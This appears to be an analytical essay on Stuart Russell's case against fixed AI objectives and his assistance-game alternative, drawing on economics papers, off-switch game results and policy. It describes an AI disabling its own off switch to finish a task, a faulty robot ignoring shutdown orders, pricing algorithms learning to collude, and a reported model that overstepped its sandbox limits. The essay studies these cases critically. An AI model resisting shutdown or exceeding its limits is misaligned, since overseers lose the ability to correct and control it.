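Russell's best reply is that earlier technologies were not general in his sense. A factory owner who bought electric motors still needed engineers to redesign the building and workers who could run the new machines, and it took time to find and train them. A general-purpose AI could do the redesign itself and quickly learn whatever else the factory needed, so a shortage of skill could never hold it back for long, and with good enough robots, neither could a shortage of labour. The history of steam and electricity is therefore a poor guide to general-purpose AI.

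Other delays have little to do with skill. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They do not treat such delays as permanent, and want to know whether simulations or different rules could make testing faster. A very capable AI could help answer that question, but a legislature would still have to change the law.

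In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones, one of the three economists who wrote the 2018 paper, considers the case where machines can perform every task a person can. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth would accelerate beyond the 2 per cent a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. For example, a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive.

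AI's generality would probably remove enough bottlenecks for it to spread faster than electricity did. Ten years still looks too short to reach Russell's goal, which requires houses, roads and power stations for billions of people as well as better software. For the economy to grow by 26 per cent a year, all of these would have to expand at roughly that rate.

The bottlenecks also make it harder to have both Russell's tenfold economy and his economy of well-paid human services than it seems when he describes them separately. Better machines can't shorten an hour with a human therapist. If people insist on human therapists, tutors and carers, that work will hold back growth in the way Baumol described. It will also take a rising share of spending, and the people who do it could earn much more than a babysitter does now. If people are content with machines, output can grow faster, but there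 is less to keep wages up.

### The evidence so far

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, report field tests in which generative AI made people more productive at writing, programming and answering customer calls. They still describe its effect on labour productivity as uncertain. But they expect productivity to grow faster in future, because they find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and, as Crafts thought possible for AI, a new method of invention.

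Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from the end of 2025 in which half of American workers had used AI in their jobs but only 13 per cent used it every day. The US Census Bureau found about 17 per cent of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 per cent the previous November. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, nearly all of them small or medium-sized, and McKinsey's respondents are mostly from large corporations, so big companies seem to be well ahead in using AI.

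The clearest signs of job disruption that Baily and colleagues mention are in the information sector, which employs many programmers. The share of job advertisements there that mention AI skills rose from 10 per cent in 2021 to 31 per cent in May 2026, compared with 7 per cent across all sectors. Growth in demand for programmers slowed noticeably after the release of ChatGPT. Slower growth in demand is far from falling employment in virtually every sector, and it can have other causes, such as higher interest rates. Programmers also felt the change early, whereas Russell's examples were warehouse workers and taxi drivers.

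Baily and colleagues also describe what slows companies' adoption of AI, including regulation, high costs and a shortage of skilled staff. This fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that organizations determine how fast AI is adopted. But Russell's general-purpose AI would remove companies' need for people who know how to put AI to use, though it would do much less about regulation.

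## The case against fixed objectives and what it asks of policymakers

If machines take over as much work as Russell expects, people will also hand them more decisions. In the 2022 version of the essay, Russell gives a three-step argument against letting machines pursue fixed objectives.

The argument starts from two familiar claims, that people cannot fully specify what they want and that a machine ignores whatever they leave out. The third claim is that a very capable machine may act to stop people from interfering, because interference makes its objective harder to reach.

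The last step does not require a survival instinct. Russell's slogan for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent, so a robot that can find this plan has a reason to carry it out.

Some steps in the argument are better supported than others. Hardly anyone would claim to have written a complete objective for running a hospital. But the last step requires a machine that can represent its own off switch and plan around it, which most software cannot do.

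### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), published in the same special issue as Russell's essay, provides an example of the first two steps. This comparison is an interpretation, since Russell does not make it in the 2022 version. The article describes simulations in which each firm's pricing algorithm had a single objective, the firm's own long-run profit, and learned by trial and error. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate. Two of them typically ended up charging well above the competitive price and captured about 80 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made.

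To find out how, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price too, and the price war lasted several periods before both returned to high prices. Without exchanging messages, the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting as members of a cartel do.

The working paper also covers German petrol stations. The researchers could not see which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations adjusted their prices. In local markets with two stations, average margins rose by about 28 per cent when both adopted the software and did not change when only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the algorithms needing time to learn.

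*Artificial Collusion* is more sceptical. It objects that competitors in such simulations commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings, at the same time, which would itself seem to require a cartel agreement. Assad and colleagues partly answer this objection, because algorithms that had learned in separate simulated markets soon returned to high prices when the researchers put them together. The German evidence doesn't depend on the simulations, but the researchers didn't know which algorithms the stations used, and rivals may have bought the same one.

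If the algorithms did collude, they did exactly what their objective required, which left out the interests of customers. However, the owner of a petrol station may be quite happy with the result, so if the machine asked for guidance, the owner might tell it to carry on. Russell's remedy would help here only if the machine also served the customers.

Assad and colleagues suggest changing the market instead. An online marketplace could display sellers that cut prices more prominently, which would make collusion less profitable. Regulators could also test algorithms by forcing a price cut, as the researchers did. Existing competition law was little help, because authorities usually prove a cartel by showing that people communicated.

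### How an assistance game works

Russell's alternative is the assistance game. In the simplest case it has two players, a person and a robot, who receive the same reward,

R(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ),

where *s* is the situation, *a*ₕ and *a*ᵣ are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts only with a prior, a set of probabilities for the values θ might have, and revises them whenever the person does something:

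P(θ | action) ∝ P(θ) × P(action | θ).

Suppose the robot initially thinks someone is equally likely to want tea or coffee. People who want coffee reach for the grinder 90 per cent of the time, and people who want tea do so 10 per cent of the time. If the person reaches for the grinder, the probability that they want coffee rises to 90 per cent. Requests, commands and even inaction can be evidence in the same way. The person may also act differently because the robot is watching, for example by demonstrating a task slowly, and the robot can take this into account.

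Uncertainty about θ changes the machine's behavior only because the machine can still learn more about θ from the person. As Russell points out, a machine that could never learn more might as well average the possible objectives and pursue the average, which would return it to the standard model.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a small assistance game to work out when a robot gains by letting a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

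Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3, and that the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Deferring is worth 4.5 more than acting, because the person prevents a loss of 15 in three cases out of ten. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, which is the average result with the information minus the best average result without it. Free information can't have a negative value to someone who uses it well, since they can always ignore it. For the same reason, the robot never loses by deferring to a person who always judges correctly, and it gains whenever it gives some probability to both a good and a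 bad outcome.

People make mistakes, though. If the person blocks a good action or allows a bad one with probability *e*, deferring yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 15 × *e* = 7 − 11.5*e*.

Deferring beats acting at once only while *e* is below about 0.39. The limit depends heavily on how sure the robot is. If it gives the action a 99 per cent chance of being good, deferring helps only if the person errs less than about 1.5 per cent of the time. A robot that has learned a lot about what people want therefore has little reason to let them overrule it, which is fine if what it has learned is true.

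A robot should not always defer to people. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also warn against simply making robots more uncertain, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them. This loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

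### What the proofs assume

Russell mentions two other formal results. One is that a robot that solves an assistance game does people no harm on average, provided that its prior meets certain conditions, including that it does not rule out what people really want. The other is that a robot will generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know. For example, a cleaning robot that knew nothing about vases would leave them where they were. This is sensible if people have already arranged the world roughly as they like it, but not in a case like a flooded kitchen, where the robot should not leave the water alone.

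The off-switch result assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking, that the person and the robot share the same goal, and that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, drops the last assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. If the versions don't match, running the old code does slight harm and running the new code crashes the computer.

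The average payoff is at most 1 if the assistant always asks first, but it rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. An assistant with exactly the right goal should therefore sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational user. Giving the user more information can even make the assistant defer less. The problem disappears if either can tell the other everything they know, but a very capable machine may know far more than it can explain to a person.

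### Wrong models and fallible people

An assistance game still needs someone to program the prior and the set of possible preferences. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot with a 10 per cent chance of a programming error that reverses a sign. In some situations, the faulty robot calculates a gain of 54 from an action that actually leaves the person 50 worse off. An order to shut down doesn't change the calculation, so the robot carries on. Carey points out that people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, so the switch should not depend on the rest of the program being right. A hard-wired switch works better in this example, unless the robot can find a way to avoid it.

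Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found that a robot with a correct model does better if it sometimes disobeys people who make mistakes. But if its model leaves out something people care about, it disobeys too often and may do worse than a robot that follows every order. Adding irrelevant possibilities to the model makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience until the models are better.

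This result is awkward for Russell because designers who follow his proposal no longer need to list everything people want, but must still include everything people might want, and they could again leave something out. The new task is easier, since a broad list of possibilities can be useful even if many of them are wrong. Carey replies that no computer could reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. Russell's proposal also allows engineers to add a hard-wired switch, and Carey's example is a good reason to add one.

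The robot also has to work out preferences from people's mistakes. If a chess player makes a losing move, a machine that assumed perfect rationality would wrongly conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell says machines will need to model how people actually think, including their limited ability to plan.

### Whose preferences, and when

Some critics doubt that people have complete preferences for a machine to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values have no common scale. Someone choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent, for example, may have no underlying measure that determines which is better. The paper argues that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one.

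The objection is strong against Russell's most ambitious definition, in which preferences rank entire futures, but it matters less for everyday tasks. A robot that proposes to delete some files can act on the user's answer without a ranking of every life the user might lead. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), has since helped to design an assistant that uses an assistance game but represents what the user wants in ordinary language.

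Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or those the same person will have in 2035. He also warns that the machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, which he compares to propaganda. The off-switch game does not solve this problem, because someone whose preferences the machine has changed may sincerely approve of what it does.

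People's preferences also conflict. UC Berkeley lecture slides from 2021 describe a classic result by the economist John Harsanyi. If people agree about how likely different futures are, any policy that can't be changed to benefit one person without harming another maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. If they disagree, the weights shift towards those whose predictions come true. Suppose two people start with equal weight, and one gives rain an 80 per cent chance while the other gives it 20 per cent. If it rains, the first person then counts four times as much as the second. Both would accept this in advance, because each expects to be right. But the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, and choosing them is the political question.

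Russell presents these as open research problems, not as reasons to keep fixed objectives. This is fair because a designer who writes a fixed objective also has to decide whose interests count, and may do so without noticing.

### Do today's language models fit the argument?

Companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a program learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the program scores highly. Nobody writes the objective by hand, so this is not quite the standard model. But training still maximizes the predicted score, and an answer that people mistake for a good one scores as well as an answer that is good.

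Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add in *AssistanceZero* that rewarding single replies discourages a chatbot from asking what the user meant. Russell's test is whether the machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it is in use. Chatbots partly meet this test. They adjust when users tell them what they want, which users do constantly, but their training does not ensure that they treat those words as evidence about a goal they might have misunderstood.

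Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, also showed that assistance games can work on a larger scale. Their assistant helped people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments. The assistant predicted the plan from what the person built, then searched for useful actions. When someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed others.

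With a simulated partner, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the partner's building actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. The researchers did not compare it with an assistant trained on human feedback, because that approach was hard to apply to the game. Using the assistant's training method on language models was still a plan.

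Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied assistance games to language models without retraining them. Their assistant lists what the user might mean, estimates how much an answer would improve the result, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the user's trouble. In the earlier off-switch example, it would ask the question as long as the user's trouble came to less than 4.5. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences, while a model trained for the purpose satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

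They also found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning. The extra effort seemed to go into producing a better answer to the question the model assumed it had been asked. Although the users were simulated, this supports Russell's view that greater ability does not by itself make a machine check what people want.

Computation remains an obstacle because assistance games are intractable in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of them that a robot can solve exactly because the person's first action reveals the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated version that approach about 63 per cent of the best possible result, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee more under a standard assumption in complexity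 theory.

The most direct evidence about current systems comes from companies' own incidents. In mid-2026 OpenAI described a model that took unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that it was the model that had disproved Erdős's conjecture. In his view, OpenAI had trained the model to work for long periods without giving up, and it kept going when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment that restricts its actions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored access with closer monitoring.

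This looks like the second step of Russell's argument. The model pursued the task and gave too little weight to a limit people had set, whereas a machine in an assistance game would have treated the limit as evidence of what they wanted. But OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and forgetting an instruction is a different fault from overriding it. The model also did not stop OpenAI from pausing it.

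### What Russell asks of policymakers

In the 2022 version, Russell wants researchers to agree first on the basic ideas and on designs for "provably beneficial AI". Regulators would then have something concrete to require. He expects economic incentives to favour strict standards early, because one serious failure would damage a whole industry. As a small-scale precedent, he cites the machine-checkable software standards that mobile phone apps must meet.

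The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because a program can check whether an app requests access to a camera, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a language model is uncertain about its user's goals. Companies may also prefer to release a product first and let the industry share the damage.

Russell is pessimistic about enforcement. Someone who wanted to take over the world could remove the safeguards and deploy a badly designed system, and he points to the world's poor record against malicious software. He mentions the fictional ban on intelligent machines in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, but hopes for a less drastic solution.

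Russell has also asked for restrictions on what companies build or what machines do, which a regulator could apply without first settling how a machine should represent human preferences. Radio Davos' *The promises and perils of AI* describes his work at the United Nations for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2023 he signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that systems that break into other computers or copy themselves should have a mandatory off switch.

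The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is closer to these later proposals than to the 2022 plan. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. For uses it classes as high-risk, it provides for human overseers who can interrupt a system with a stop button or something similar. The Act does not require the system to be uncertain about its objective, so a machine built on the standard model could comply. The stop button is therefore closer to Carey's hard-wired switch than to Russell's robot, which has its own reason to defer.

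Neither approach deals with Russell's remaining worry, that people will come to depend on machines that work well. He refers to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine runs civilization and people lose the ability to look after themselves. A machine that understood people's long-term interests might refuse some requests so that people kept their skills. But Russell expects people to be tempted to build machines that help a little more than they should, because effort is tiring.
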